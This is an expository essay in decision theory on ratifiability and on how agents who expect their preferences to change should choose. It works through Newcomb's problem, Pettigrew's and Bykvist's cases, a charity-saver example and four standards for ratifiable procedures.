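# Ratifiable decision procedures for agents who expect their preferences to change

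## Preference change and the choice of a procedure

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences, and most of it treats those preferences as fixed. But people's preferences change, and people often expect the change. Someone on the political left at twenty-five may expect to be on the right at sixty, and many people who plan to have a child expect to care about different things once it arrives. Such an agent has to decide what to do today and also which procedure to use for its decisions from now on, and its later self may judge that procedure differently. A decision procedure is *ratifiable*, roughly, if the agent would still endorse it when judging it by the preferences it holds at each of the times in question. There are several ways to make this definition precise, and a procedure may satisfy one and not another.

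Philosophers and economists have approached the problem in different ways, under names such as dynamic choice, time inconsistency and choosing for changing selves. A *self* here is the agent at one time, with the preferences it holds then. The word implies no metaphysical view, so someone who thinks that a person remains the same person from birth to death can still speak of that person's self at forty and self at seventy, and ask whether the two want the same things.

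### Acts, outcomes and utilities

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Its model of a decision starts from the *acts* open to the agent and a set of *states*, the ways the world might be for all the agent knows. An act together with a state makes an *outcome*. The agent has a *credence* in each state, a number from 0 to 1 for how confident it is that the state obtains if it performs the act. It also has a *utility* for each outcome, a number for how much it values that outcome, all things considered. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the credences:

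V(a) = Σ P(s‖a) × U(a & s), summed over the states s.

On this theory a rational agent never picks an act when another act open to it has a higher expected utility.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates the model with a learner driver who has a test in four weeks and wonders whether to practise. The numbers used here are not his. If she practises, passing has utility 8 and failing 0, and she gives herself a 0.9 chance of passing. If she does not practise, passing has utility 10 and failing 2, and she gives herself a 0.4 chance of passing. Practising then has expected utility 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, and not practising has 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, so she should practise.

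If we double every utility and add one, the new numbers represent the same preferences equally well, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius readings represent the same temperatures. Decision theorists therefore say that a utility function is unique only up to a positive linear transformation. We can meaningfully say that the learner prefers one outcome to another, or that one gap between outcomes is twice as wide as another, but not that she values one outcome four times as much as another. And since each self has its own scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, nothing so far lets us compare one self's 7 with another self's 7.

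### Kinds of preference change

Suppose the learner hears that the local examiner passes nearly everybody. Her credence in passing rises to 0.95 with practice and 0.9 without. The expected utilities become 7.6 and 9.2, so she now prefers not to practise. Her preference between the acts has reversed, but her utilities for the outcomes are the same as before. Now suppose instead that she hears nothing about the examiner but stops caring about a licence, so that both outcomes with practice have utility 0 for her and both outcomes without it have utility 2. Again she prefers not to practise, but this time because her utilities have changed rather than her credences. Only this second kind of change, a change in basic preferences, is a problem for expected utility theory, which already accounts for preferences that change only in response to new information.

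News can also change someone's basic preferences without giving them a reason for the change. In a later survey, *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) mentions people whose values change after they are diagnosed with a serious illness. He suggests that the shock of the news may cause the change, or that illness lets them see parts of society from the outside. A change caused by the shock is a change in basic preferences, but if they now see facts they had missed, some of the change may be ordinary learning.

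Some theorists doubt that basic preferences ever change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that tastes are stable, and tried to explain even addiction and the power of advertising on that assumption. The idea is plausible for simple pleasures. Erik, a character in Pettigrew's book, can pay £50 now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love it today but will probably not enjoy it then. Erik could be said to want bodily pleasure at both ages, with only its source changing. Pettigrew accepts this account of Erik but denies that it covers every case. Another character, Aneri, must choose between police training and a post as a conservation officer. She now values conformity a little more than self-direction, and she expects police work to make her value conformity a good deal more. The best candidate for what she wants throughout seems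 to be "whatever I endorse at the time", with a life scored by how well each moment satisfies the wants of that moment.

Pettigrew gives a counterexample to that way of scoring. Chinara longs to have written a novel, but she knows that the longing will fade once she finishes it. At no moment will she have what she wants at that moment, yet she is surely not irrational to start writing. In a footnote, Pettigrew allows for a variant that avoids the counterexample, in which the self at each moment scores the whole life and the scores are added up. But anyone who adopts this variant accepts that the selves value the same life differently and is now asking how to combine their scores. So the doubt about basic change, if pursued far enough, leads back to the original problem in different terms.

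Basic changes differ in whether they depend on the agent's choice. Fernando, also from Pettigrew's book, can opt irrevocably into a scheme under which his pension fund will give a tenth of his payments to effective charities after he retires. He likes the idea now but expects that at retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. That change will happen whether or not he opts in. Aneri's change depends on which job she takes, since her values will stay the same if she becomes a conservation officer. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they do not. Here the act determines which preferences the agent will later judge it by.

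Time alone can also reverse a preference. Most people discount future rewards, often in a way that gives disproportionate weight to near ones. Suppose an agent values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and must choose between a reward of 5 in ten days and a reward of 10 in thirteen. Today the smaller reward is worth 5/11, or about 0.45, and the larger 10/14, or about 0.71. On the tenth day the smaller is worth 5 and the larger only 2.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the example of a person who means to save for retirement but prefers one last indulgence each time a contribution falls due. She can end up with a life she never planned even if she predicts every reversal.

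How long a preference change lasts also seems to matter, at least to people's sympathies. After five minutes on social media, a person may want thirty, then regret it by the time they log off. Pettigrew suggests that people may side with the earlier self against temptation because the change is so brief. They are not as confident in siding with the earlier self against a new parent, whose values may last a lifetime.

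Finally, an agent may be certain that its preferences will change or only think it likely. Aneri bases her expectation on how people in her position tend to turn out. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences, such as parenthood, transform a person so deeply that nobody can know beforehand what living through them will be worth. Pettigrew's blog post on her work, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), offers a partial remedy. The agent assigns credences to pairs of a state of the world and an overall utility function, then takes expectations over the pairs. If its acts can alter its later values, it uses its credences about what would follow from each act, including those values. This method accounts for the uncertainty but does not determine how much the later values should count, because the overall utility function used in the calculation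 already includes that weighting.

### Whose utilities?

The formula for expected utility contains a single utility function, U. An agent whose utilities are U₁ today and U₂ in ten years can put either into the formula, and the same act may rank best under U₁ and worst under U₂. Expected utility theory doesn't specify which to use. The usual axioms, such as the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, don't help either, because they constrain only the preferences an agent holds at one time. An agent can satisfy all of them on Monday and again on Friday with different preferences.

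One might reply that there is no gap here, because my present utilities already reflect everything I care about, including whatever weight I give to the wishes of my later selves. I should therefore just use my present utilities. The philosopher Sarah Moss pressed Pettigrew on this point, and he concedes it to anyone who regards utilities as only a way to represent preferences among acts. But he takes utilities to be real attitudes that come before such preferences. On his view, a person has *local* utilities, which reflect what she values at a given time, and the open question is how these should affect the utilities she uses to make decisions.

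Readers who do not share that realism need not be persuaded by his answer, but they face the problem in another form. If every self consults only its present utilities, the agent is following a particular procedure over time, and its earlier self, judging only by its own present utilities, may wish that its successors followed a different one. The reply settles which utilities the earlier self should use today, but not which procedure those utilities favour for the years ahead, or whether the later selves would go along with it.

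A general rule in favour of present or future utilities seems unable to fill the gap, because Pettigrew reaches different verdicts on three cases in his post. In the first, you can pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list for a water park that you will no longer care for when your turn comes. He thinks you should go by your future utilities and save the money. In the second, you can fix today the immigration policy your country will have in twenty years, and you expect your views to have drifted from liberal to illiberal by then. He thinks you should go by your present utilities, since you regard the later ones as mistaken. In the third, you must choose between a deepening friendship and a dream job abroad, and both sets of utilities seem to him to count.

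The water park case is weaker evidence than the other two because it is nearly the same as Erik's theme park, which Pettigrew later explained without any change in basic values. The verdicts in the other two cases are harder to explain away. They are one philosopher's intuitions, but a rule that always favors present preferences, or always favors future ones, would have to reject at least one of them.

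### The saver

The running example is an invented case that resembles Fernando's case and Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who expects to inherit land and lose those ideals. A saver wants to give some savings to charity but knows that in later life they will want the money for themselves. The saver's present self, the first self, can either pay a lawyer's fee and sign a binding deed that gives the savings away, or wait. If it waits, the later, second self decides whether to give the money away, split it with the charity or keep it.

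| Outcome | Utility for the first self | Utility for the second self |
|---|---|---|
| Deed: the first self signs and pays the fee | 6 | −1 |
| Give: the first self waits, the second gives all | 10 | 0 |
| Split: the first self waits, the second gives half | 7 | 7 |
| Keep: the first self waits, the second keeps all | 0 | 10 |

The change is basic, since both selves know the same things about charities. It happens whether or not the first self signs, and the first self is certain that it will happen. The example therefore avoids several of the complications above, and the remaining difficulty is due only to the disagreement between the two selves.

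The two selves disagree only in part. The first self ranks the outcomes give, split, deed, keep, and the second ranks them keep, split, give, deed. They rank giving, splitting and keeping in opposite orders, and they disagree about whether the deed is better than keeping. But both would rather see the second self give the money freely than pay a lawyer to force the gift, and both prefer the split to the deed. The split has utility 7 for each self, but this does not mean that it pleases them equally, because every number in the first column could be doubled without changing what the first self wants.

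A *plan* specifies what to do at every point of choice that may arise. The saver has two such points, with two acts at the earlier and three at the later, and hence six plans. The three that begin with signing lead to the same outcome, though they differ on what the second self would do if the first had waited. A *procedure* is a rule that turns the situation, the history so far and the utilities of the selves into an act at every point of choice, so it is more general than a plan and yields one for anyone in any situation. Following the utilities you hold at the time is a procedure, and at the saver's later point of choice it leads to keeping the money. Following the utilities of your earliest self is another, and it leads to giving the money away. Neither leads to the split, which both selves rank second, but a procedure that weighs their utilities together might.

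Suppose the first self chooses act by act. Signing has utility 6, while the expected utility of waiting depends on what the second self will do. If the first self has credence g that the second self will give and credence s that the second self will split, waiting has expected utility 10g + 7s, and is better than signing only if that sum exceeds 6. With equal credence in all three acts, the sum is about 5.7, so the first self should sign. If it rules out a full gift, it should wait only if its credence in a split is greater than six-sevenths.

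The arithmetic is sound, but the saver's credences are about its own later choice, which depends on the procedure it follows. A learner driver estimating her chance of passing, by contrast, is judging her skill and the examiner. An agent who takes the plan that now looks best and trusts itself to carry it out (naive choice) will set g to 1. An agent who first asks what its successor will want to do (sophisticated choice) will arrive at different numbers. The first self therefore needs a view about which procedure it will use later before it can compare its two acts. If the procedure is itself up for choice, the saver cannot use the expected utility of waiting to pick one, because that value depends on the procedure picked and the two selves would score the candidates differently.

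## Ratifiable acts, and choices that change what one prefers

The term "ratifiable" originally applied to single acts by agents whose utilities stay fixed. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced it in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* to solve a puzzle about choices that change what an agent believes. We have to extend it to cover choices that change what an agent wants, and the extended version is harder to defend.

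### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take that box alone, and nothing otherwise. Since the contents no longer depend on the agent, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. But agents who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1 million, compared with $1,000 for agents who take both.

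Expected utility depends on how confident the agent is in each state if it performs the act, and this "if" is ambiguous. Jeffrey's original theory uses the agent's credence in the state conditional on the act, treating the act like any other evidence. If the agent thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. Causal decision theorists object that the act is only a sign that the million is there and does not cause it to be there. They use the agent's credences in states that it cannot influence, and conclude that it should take both boxes. Jeffrey came to accept that his theory gave the wrong answer. In *Decision*, he describes Newcomb problems as ones in which acts are mere symptoms of conditions that the agent would promote or prevent if it could.

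His remedy was that people should choose on behalf of the person they expect to be once they have chosen, as the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains. Someone who has decided to take only the opaque box is nearly sure that it holds a million dollars. Given that belief, the opaque box alone is worth $990,000 and both boxes are worth $991,000, so taking one box is no longer the better option once they have chosen it. Someone who has decided to take both boxes expects the opaque box to be empty, and values both at $11,000 and the opaque box alone at $10,000, so taking both is still the better option. Jeffrey's agent first discards every act that would not still be best once chosen, and then maximises expected utility among the rest.

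Jeffrey stated the test informally. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives it an exact causal form:

An act A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B, where U(B | A) = Σ P(s | A) × U(B & s), summed over the states s.

The states must lie outside the agent's influence. The agent evaluates both A and its rivals with the credences it has on the supposition that it chooses A. So it treats its choice as evidence about the world, but once it has taken that evidence into account, it does not also treat the choice as evidence that favours one act over another.

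Jeffrey had hoped that the ratifiability test would let his theory reach the causal answer without using causal notions. He assumed that once an agent knows what it will choose, the act provides no further evidence about the states. Critics attacked this assumption, and Jeffrey retreated. An agent may have decided but still be unsure that it will carry out the decision, so performing the act can still provide evidence about the states. Skyrms adds that anyone who has already separated acts from states can simply maximise causal expected utility. He thinks ratifiability matters more as an equilibrium concept for a single agent, and he shows how it leads to the equilibria of game theory when several agents know enough about each other's rationality.

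### None, one or several

Skyrms proves that if an act stays ratifiable throughout the last stretch of deliberation, and the agent's conditional credences change continuously, the act has the highest causal expected utility at the moment the agent settles on it. But a decision problem may have more than one ratifiable act, or none.

In Skyrms's Nice Demon problem, a demon predicts which of two acts an agent will choose. If the prediction is correct, the agent gets 1 for the first act or 2 for the second, and otherwise it gets nothing. Both acts are ratifiable, because an agent who has settled on either one expects to get nothing by switching. The ratifiability test therefore permits the first act, even though the agent could get twice as much from the second. In the Mean Demon problem, the demon punishes correctly predicted choices instead. The agent loses 50 for the first act or 100 for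 the second if the demon predicted it, and loses nothing otherwise. Neither act is ratifiable, because whichever one the agent settles on, it expects to do better by switching. Skyrms suggests that an agent who foresees this may as well ignore ratifiability and choose the act with the highest current expected utility, even though it expects to regret the choice.

Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, weakens the test so that some act always passes. B opposes A if B has higher expected utility than A on the supposition that the agent chooses A, and no chain of further switches, each at least as good as staying put, leads from B back to A. An act is acceptable if nothing opposes it. In the Mean Demon problem, switching from the first act to the second looks like an improvement, but so does switching back, so neither act opposes the other. A finite set of acts always includes an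 unopposed one. If every act had an opponent, an agent could move from act to opponent until it returned to an act it had already left, and that return would be a chain that the definition of opposition rules out. Among the unopposed acts, the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility on the supposition that it chooses that act. This rule selects the second act with the nice demon and the first with the mean one.

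### Extending the test to utilities

Weirich means to cover options that change "beliefs and desires", and he indexes both the credences and the utilities in his formula to the option under consideration. However, his worked examples all involve predictors, so only beliefs change in them. His formula suggests a way to extend Jeffrey's idea to cases where the agent's choice changes its utilities but not its beliefs. Let U_A be the utilities the agent would have after choosing A. Then A is ratifiable in the extended sense if U_A(A) ≥ U_A(B) for every alternative B.

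Two small cases with illustrative numbers show what can happen.

| Case | Utilities after choosing | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | A | 5 | 3 |
| Self-confirming | B | 3 | 5 |
| Self-frustrating | A | 3 | 5 |
| Self-frustrating | B | 5 | 3 |

In the self-confirming case, both acts are ratifiable. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives the example of a philosopher who can teach in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life they choose. In the self-frustrating case, neither act is ratifiable. In Bykvist's marriage example, a person who marries will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and so find their own marriage wanting, but will keep less exacting standards if they stay single. Pettigrew gives a similar example, in which Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she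 writes it, her literary standards will rise above what the novel can meet, and she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are, and she will wish she had.

In Newcomb's problem, a choice changes an agent's beliefs by providing evidence. It makes sense to defer to the person who has chosen, because they know something that the deliberating person didn't. This reason for deferring may be missing when the test is extended to changes in preference, since a married person with higher standards need not know anything that the single person doesn't. One of Skyrms's results illustrates the difference. He proves that an agent can be sure of choosing a ratifiable act if it knows that it will gather some information, update on it and then maximise expected utility, and also knows how it would break ties. The proof relies on the principle that an act which is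 best given each of several pieces of information is also best given that one of them has arrived. That holds only if the same utilities apply throughout. If the act changes the utilities, an agent can know both that it will maximise its present expected utility and that it will dislike the result.

Those who still want to respect the regret can choose between two principles that Joyce (2009) distinguishes for changing beliefs in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. Under the strong principle, it is irrational to choose anything you know you will regret choosing. Under the weak one, this is irrational only if some alternative would leave you without regret. Applied to changing utilities, the strong principle makes both marrying and staying single irrational, while the weak principle rules out neither.

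### Whether tossing a coin helps

Game theorists often restore an equilibrium by letting players randomise. Whether that works in the self-frustrating case depends on what makes the utilities shift.

Suppose first that they shift with the agent's inclination. Let p be the probability with which the agent is inclined to do A, and suppose its utilities are a blend of those it would have after A and after B, in the proportions p and 1 − p. Then:

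U_p(A) = 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p

U_p(B) = 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p

At p = ½, both acts are worth 4, and so is any mixture of them. An agent who commits to a fair coin therefore has no reason to prefer anything else, so the half-half mixture is ratifiable. It is the only ratifiable option, because leaning towards either act makes the other more attractive. A house-hunter might be like this if they mainly notice the faults of whichever house they are leaning towards. In the self-confirming case, the half-half mixture is also ratifiable, but it is unstable because the slightest lean towards A makes A the better act, which strengthens the lean.

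Now suppose that the utilities shift only with the act performed. The agent tosses the coin and does A on heads or B on tails. Either way, it then values what it did at 3 and the alternative at 5. It can be certain before the toss that it will wish the coin had landed the other way, so the mixture fails. Skyrms raises a parallel difficulty for the Mean Demon, since tossing the coin makes the agent no safer if the demon can predict the result.

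Bykvist's marriage example and Cheragh's novel both seem to be of this second kind. The person's standards rise from living in the marriage, and Cheragh's rise from writing the novel. If so, tossing a coin cannot give either of them a choice they will endorse.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often reason in a way that treats the extended test as enough to justify a choice. Pettigrew imagines someone with a free evening who could go for a run or watch a film. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

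1. If she runs, she will afterwards assign a higher utility to having run than to having watched the film.
2. If she watches the film, she will not afterwards assign a higher utility to having watched it than to having run.
3. So she must go for the run.

She needs the second premise because she might be glad of whichever choice she makes. Without it, she can at most conclude that running is permissible. In the notation above, the first premise is that U_run(run) > U_run(film), which makes running ratifiable in the extended sense. The second is that U_film(film) ≤ U_film(run), so the film is ratifiable only if the two utilities are equal.

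The reasoning sounds sensible for an evening's exercise, but much less so for Pettigrew's example of Deborah, which resembles cases discussed by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah wants a baby and currently has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. But she expects to bond so closely with any child she has that she would not wish for a different one, so if she conceives now, she will be glad she did. Few people would accept this as a reason to think conceiving now is permissible. Since she would also be glad to have waited, both options are ratifiable.

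Pettigrew thinks the reasoning goes wrong by leaving out her present utilities. Her later selves would be equally content with their respective children, but she now strongly prefers to wait, and he thinks this preference settles the matter. His own theory, which takes a weighted sum of the utilities of all one's selves, also implies that she should wait. He accepts that a conflict with his theory is not by itself an argument against the reasoning, and he relies on examples to show what is wrong with it.

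His second objection is that the reasoning relies on the wrong comparison. Someone must choose between a bleak book and a frothy one and is indifferent for now, but whichever they read will change their mood. The bleak book will lower their spirits, and they will then value having read it at, say, 2 and the frothy one at 1. The frothy book will lift their spirits, and they will then value having read it at 9 and the bleak one at 5. They would be glad of either choice, yet the frothy book seems clearly better. According to Pettigrew, they should compare U_bleak(bleak), which is 2, with U_frothy(frothy), which is 9, and it doesn't matter how they would rank the frothy book after reading the bleak one.

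So the better choice may not be ratifiable. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a reader chooses between a story about two friends and a story about a large group. The story about two friends will cheer them up but leave them wishing they had read the other. They will then value it at perhaps 8 and the other at 9. The story about the group will depress them, but they will think the other would have been worse, valuing the group story at perhaps 2 and the other at 1. Only the story about the group is ratifiable, but Pettigrew recommends the one about two friends. He sees no paradox because he separates preferring a different outcome from thinking that one should have chosen differently. He takes ratifiability to rule out only choices that one will come to think mistaken. A reader can wish they had the other story's outcome and still agree, on reflection, that they chose correctly by the right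 rule.

Pettigrew makes this more intuitive with two menus. On the first, the diner takes a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, then eats the sorbet. On the second, they take a pill that makes them hate both, chocolate slightly less, then eat the chocolate. The first menu is obviously better, although the diner will prefer chocolate to lemon either way. But a diner who is enjoying the sorbet may wish for chocolate without wishing for the second menu, which would have made them hate chocolate. If we count the pill as part of the outcome, the first menu may therefore be ratifiable, which weakens the example. The book example avoids this problem only if the reader prefers the whole outcome in which they read the depressing book.

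### Bykvist's answer to the marriage problem

Bykvist considers ratifiability in a footnote, as a way to repair the view that our actual preferences determine what is best for us. On that view, becoming a fiddler is best for the philosopher if they become one, and teaching in Oxford is best if they go there. They would have to know what they will do before they could work out what they should do, which would leave them nothing to deliberate about. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, examine theories with a similar feature, on which what an agent ought to do can depend on what it believes it will do. Looking for a ratifiable option gives a stable answer when exactly one option is ratifiable. But Bykvist points out that no option is ratifiable in the marriage case, and he thinks there must still be a right choice.

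He proposes judging each life by how the person would feel about it while leading it, ignoring how they would feel about the life they didn't lead. In one of his numerical versions of the problem, a person leading the first life values it at −2 and the second at 0. A person leading the second life values it at 6 and the first at 8. Whichever life they lead, they would prefer the other, but the second is better for them because 6 is greater than −2. Applying the same method to the self-frustrating case in the table gives a tie, 3 to 3.

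Bykvist supports the proposal with a case in which a person would prefer the first of two lives whichever they led. If they led the first, they would be indifferent to it and dislike the second. If they led the second, they would like both, but the first more. Only the first life is ratifiable, yet they would be happy with the second and merely indifferent to the first. The case resembles Pettigrew's example of the two tales but needs a weaker assumption. Pettigrew has to compare how strongly two selves value their outcomes, while Bykvist only has to compare a life that someone likes with one to which they are indifferent. Even this comparison requires a meaningful zero point, which ordinary utility scales lack, so Bykvist sets zero at whatever the person is indifferent towards.

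The philosopher Dennis McKerlie has argued that regret should count as well. Suppose someone is satisfied with their career but deeply regrets never having written a book that expressed their best ideas. McKerlie thinks the regret makes their life worse. Bykvist agrees that it can, but he is already counting the person's attitude to their whole life, including both the career and the regret, so subtracting more for the regret would count it twice. This seems right if the regret is a painful feeling, but less clearly right if it is a calm judgment that another life would have been better, because Bykvist simply denies that such a judgment makes a life worse.

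A bigger limitation is that Bykvist assumes a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life. His method therefore has no place for separate preferences of the present self, such as Deborah's strong preference for waiting. It also doesn't help the saver in the running example, whose preferences will change with age whether or not they sign the deed. If we apply the extended test with the saver's later utilities, waiting passes, but signing fails because the second self values the deed at −1 and would prefer any outcome of waiting. This verdict doesn't take the first self's preferences into account.

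### When the only ratifiable option is a bad one

The doubts about ratifiability so far have mostly concerned the extended test, but Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* discusses a problem, which he credits to Skyrms, for the original one. An agent can open either a black box or a white box and keep what is inside. A nearly perfect predictor has filled both boxes. If it expected the agent to open the black box, it put $2 there and $1 million in the white box. If it expected the white box, it put $1 there and $1,000 in the black box. Neither choice is ratifiable, since settling on either box is evidence that the other holds far more.

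In a variant of the problem, the agent can also open neither box and receive one cent. If the predictor foresaw this choice, it left both boxes empty. An agent who has settled on the cent therefore expects to find nothing in the boxes and has no reason to switch. Taking the cent is the only ratifiable option, even though an agent who opens either box is virtually certain to get at least a dollar. Joyce's weak principle does no better here than Jeffrey's two-stage rule, because the cent is the only choice the agent would not regret.

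Weirich's weaker test avoids this result. The two boxes form a cycle, since whichever one the agent is about to choose, the other looks better. Neither box therefore rules out the other, and the cent doesn't rule out either box. All three options pass, and the agent picks the black box because it expects to get $2 that way. Schwarz would not be satisfied, since an agent reaching for the black box knows that the white one almost certainly contains a million.

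Schwarz suggests that an agent who deliberates is selecting a state of mind, and that remaining undecided is one of the available states. The two-box problem then has a ratifiable state in which the agent is strongly inclined towards the white box but hasn't ruled out the black one. With the amounts above, the agent must give the black box a probability of about 0.1%, which makes the expected value of each box about $999. This state is still ratifiable when the agent can also take the cent, and it is plainly better than taking the cent. So a defender can still require the agent to choose a ratifiable option, and add that it should choose the best one if there are several. Schwarz is not fully convinced by his own reply, and asks what the agent should do if someone severely punishes indecision or if the agent dislikes leaving things open.

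The $999 figure also depends on what the predictor can foresee. If its prediction matches the agent's inclination but is otherwise independent of which box the agent opens, the agent can expect $999 on average. If it foresees the act itself, the agent will end up with a dollar or two and will know that the other box held much more. Rabinowicz draws a more radical conclusion about ratifiability. He once thought that the stability of a choice should carry some weight, but later argued that it gives an agent no reason for or against an option.

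The extended test faces the same problem. Suppose the self-frustrating case has a third act, C, which the agent ranks last now and would still rank last after A or B. If the agent chooses C, however, it will lose interest in the alternatives and rank C first, like someone who settles into a dull job and stops wanting anything else. C is then the only ratifiable act, even though every self except the one C creates ranks it last. To rule out C in Weirich's way, the agent has to compare how much each later self would value its own outcome, which requires a common scale for their utilities. Schwarz's reply works if inclinations alone shift the utilities, but it is of little use to the person deciding whether to marry, because they stay single while undecided.

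## What it means for a procedure to be ratifiable

A ratifiable act has to satisfy only the self that has chosen it, but a procedure may stay in use for decades, while selves with different utilities judge it. To define ratifiability for procedures, we therefore have to say which selves judge the procedure, which utilities they use and which rival procedures they consider. Philosophers and economists have no agreed definition, but we can sort their proposals under four standards.

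### Four standards

| Standard | Who judges | By which utilities | Against which rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for every self | Each self, whenever it has to choose | Its own | Every procedure available from then on |
| Step-wise stable | Each self, whenever it has to choose | Its own | A different act now, followed by the same procedure |
| Revision-proof | Each self, whenever it has to choose | Its own | Procedures that would themselves survive replacement |
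| Self-recommending | An agent using the procedure to choose among procedures | Whichever ones the procedure tells it to use | Every available procedure |

Let V_i(p | h) be the expected utility, by self i's utilities, of using procedure p from history h onwards. Then p is *optimal for every self* if V_i(p | h) ≥ V_i(q | h) for every available procedure q, every self i and every history h after which self i has to choose. This standard is hard to meet because each self compares p with procedures under which its successors would do whatever that self now likes best.

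*Step-wise stability* is easier to achieve because each self considers changing only its own next act. If a + p means doing a once and then returning to p, then p is step-wise stable when V_i(p | h) ≥ V_i(a + p | h) for every act a open to self i after h. The saver's only step-wise stable plan is to sign the deed, and to keep the money if the later choice ever arises. The second self likes keeping the money best, so the first self would get 0 by waiting but gets 6 by signing. In *Strategic Rationality*, the philosopher Spohn calls a closely related requirement the consistency constraint and credits it to the economist Robert Strotz. It allows an agent to adopt only strategies whose later parts its later selves will consider best.

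A procedure is *revision-proof* if no self prefers to replace it with another procedure that would itself survive replacement. If the problem has a last choice, we can avoid circularity by working backwards from it. A procedure survives at the last choice if it selects an act that the last self likes best. It survives at an earlier choice if it survives at all later ones and the self choosing there prefers no other procedure that also survives at all later choices. This method doesn't work if there is no last choice to start from, as with a chore that one can always leave for another day.

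A plan can be step-wise stable without being revision-proof when a later self is indifferent. Suppose the second self valued splitting the money at 10, the same as keeping it. The plan to sign, and to keep the money if the first self waits instead, would still be step-wise stable, since the first self gains nothing by waiting if the second self will keep everything. Waiting and then splitting would also be step-wise stable, and the first self values it at 7, compared with 6 for signing. The second self would have no reason to abandon the split, so only the plan to wait and split is revision-proof.

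In a problem with a last choice, any procedure that is optimal for every self is revision-proof, and any revision-proof procedure is step-wise stable. To prove the second claim, suppose some self could gain by departing once from a revision-proof procedure. A revised procedure that includes this departure would still survive revision at every later point, and that self would prefer it to the original. The original therefore could not have been revision-proof.

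A procedure is *self-recommending* if it permits its own use when an agent applies it to the choice among procedures. The agent evaluates the options by the utilities the procedure specifies, which might belong to one self, to all the selves together or to none. Self-recommendation doesn't fit into the ordering above because the selves' own utilities may play no part in it.

### Two selves with different favourites

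If two selves have different uniquely best plans for the same remaining choices, no procedure is optimal for both. A procedure yields a single plan for those choices. It is optimal for a self only if that plan is the self's best plan, because otherwise the self would prefer a procedure that yields its best plan. Since the two selves' best plans differ, no single plan can meet this condition for both.

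In the saver's case, the first self's best plan is to wait and then give everything away. This plan is worth 10 to the first self, and the next best is worth 7. Once the first self has waited, the second self's best plan is to keep everything, which is worth 10 to the second self, and the next best is again worth 7. No procedure can have the second self both give the money away and keep it. Randomizing doesn't help either, because if the second self gives with probability t and keeps otherwise, the first self expects 10t and the second expects 10(1 − t), so at least one expects less than 10.

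The proof uses only each self's own ranking, so putting their utilities on a common scale would not change the result. A cleverer procedure would not change it either, because it would still have to select something at the later choice.

Selves can disagree a good deal without reaching this limit. If both of the saver's selves valued the split at 11, waiting and then splitting would be optimal for every self, even though they would rank giving and keeping in opposite orders. A change in taste need not cause a conflict either. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) mentions someone who prefers bananas to oranges today and knows that they will prefer oranges tomorrow. The two selves conflict only if today's self wants tomorrow's lunch to include a banana rather than the orange that tomorrow's self will prefer.

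### Pettigrew's test for decision theories

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) develops self-recommendation as a test for decision theories, assuming that the agent's utilities stay the same. A decision theory is an account of how to choose means to one's ends, so it seems fair to judge the theory by how well it serves as a means. But judging means requires a decision theory, so Pettigrew applies each theory to the choice of which theory to use. He calls a theory *self-undermining* if it does not permit its own use, and he argues that no such theory can be correct.

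One of Pettigrew's arguments starts from a familiar objection to *maximin*, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst outcome. Offered either 1 unit of utility for sure or a bet that pays 3 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, a maximin agent takes the 1. Offered 1 for sure or a bet that pays 3 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, the agent takes the 1 again and ends up with 2. Taking both bets would have guaranteed 3. Pettigrew doesn't think this refutes maximin, because a tool that performs badly in one situation may make up for it in others. To judge maximin overall, we would have to weigh the situations against one another, which is what a decision theory is for. To avoid begging the question against maximin, we have to use maximin to do the weighing.

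His other argument is more direct. Suppose a self-undermining theory is correct, so that it permits exactly the options that are rationally permissible. Since it forbids its own use, using it must be irrational. But it can hardly be irrational to use a theory that always gives the right verdict.

Expected utility theory passes the test. Suppose an agent has credence P(d) that it will face decision problem d. Let E(d) be the act that expected utility theory selects in d, R(d) the act that a rival theory selects, and V the expected utility of an act in that problem. By definition, V(E(d)) is at least as high as V(R(d)) in every problem, so it must also be at least as high on average:

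Σ P(d) × V(E(d)) ≥ Σ P(d) × V(R(d)), summed over the problems d.

Pettigrew proves this only for the version of the theory in which the states are independent of the agent's acts, and leaves the causal and evidential versions for later work.

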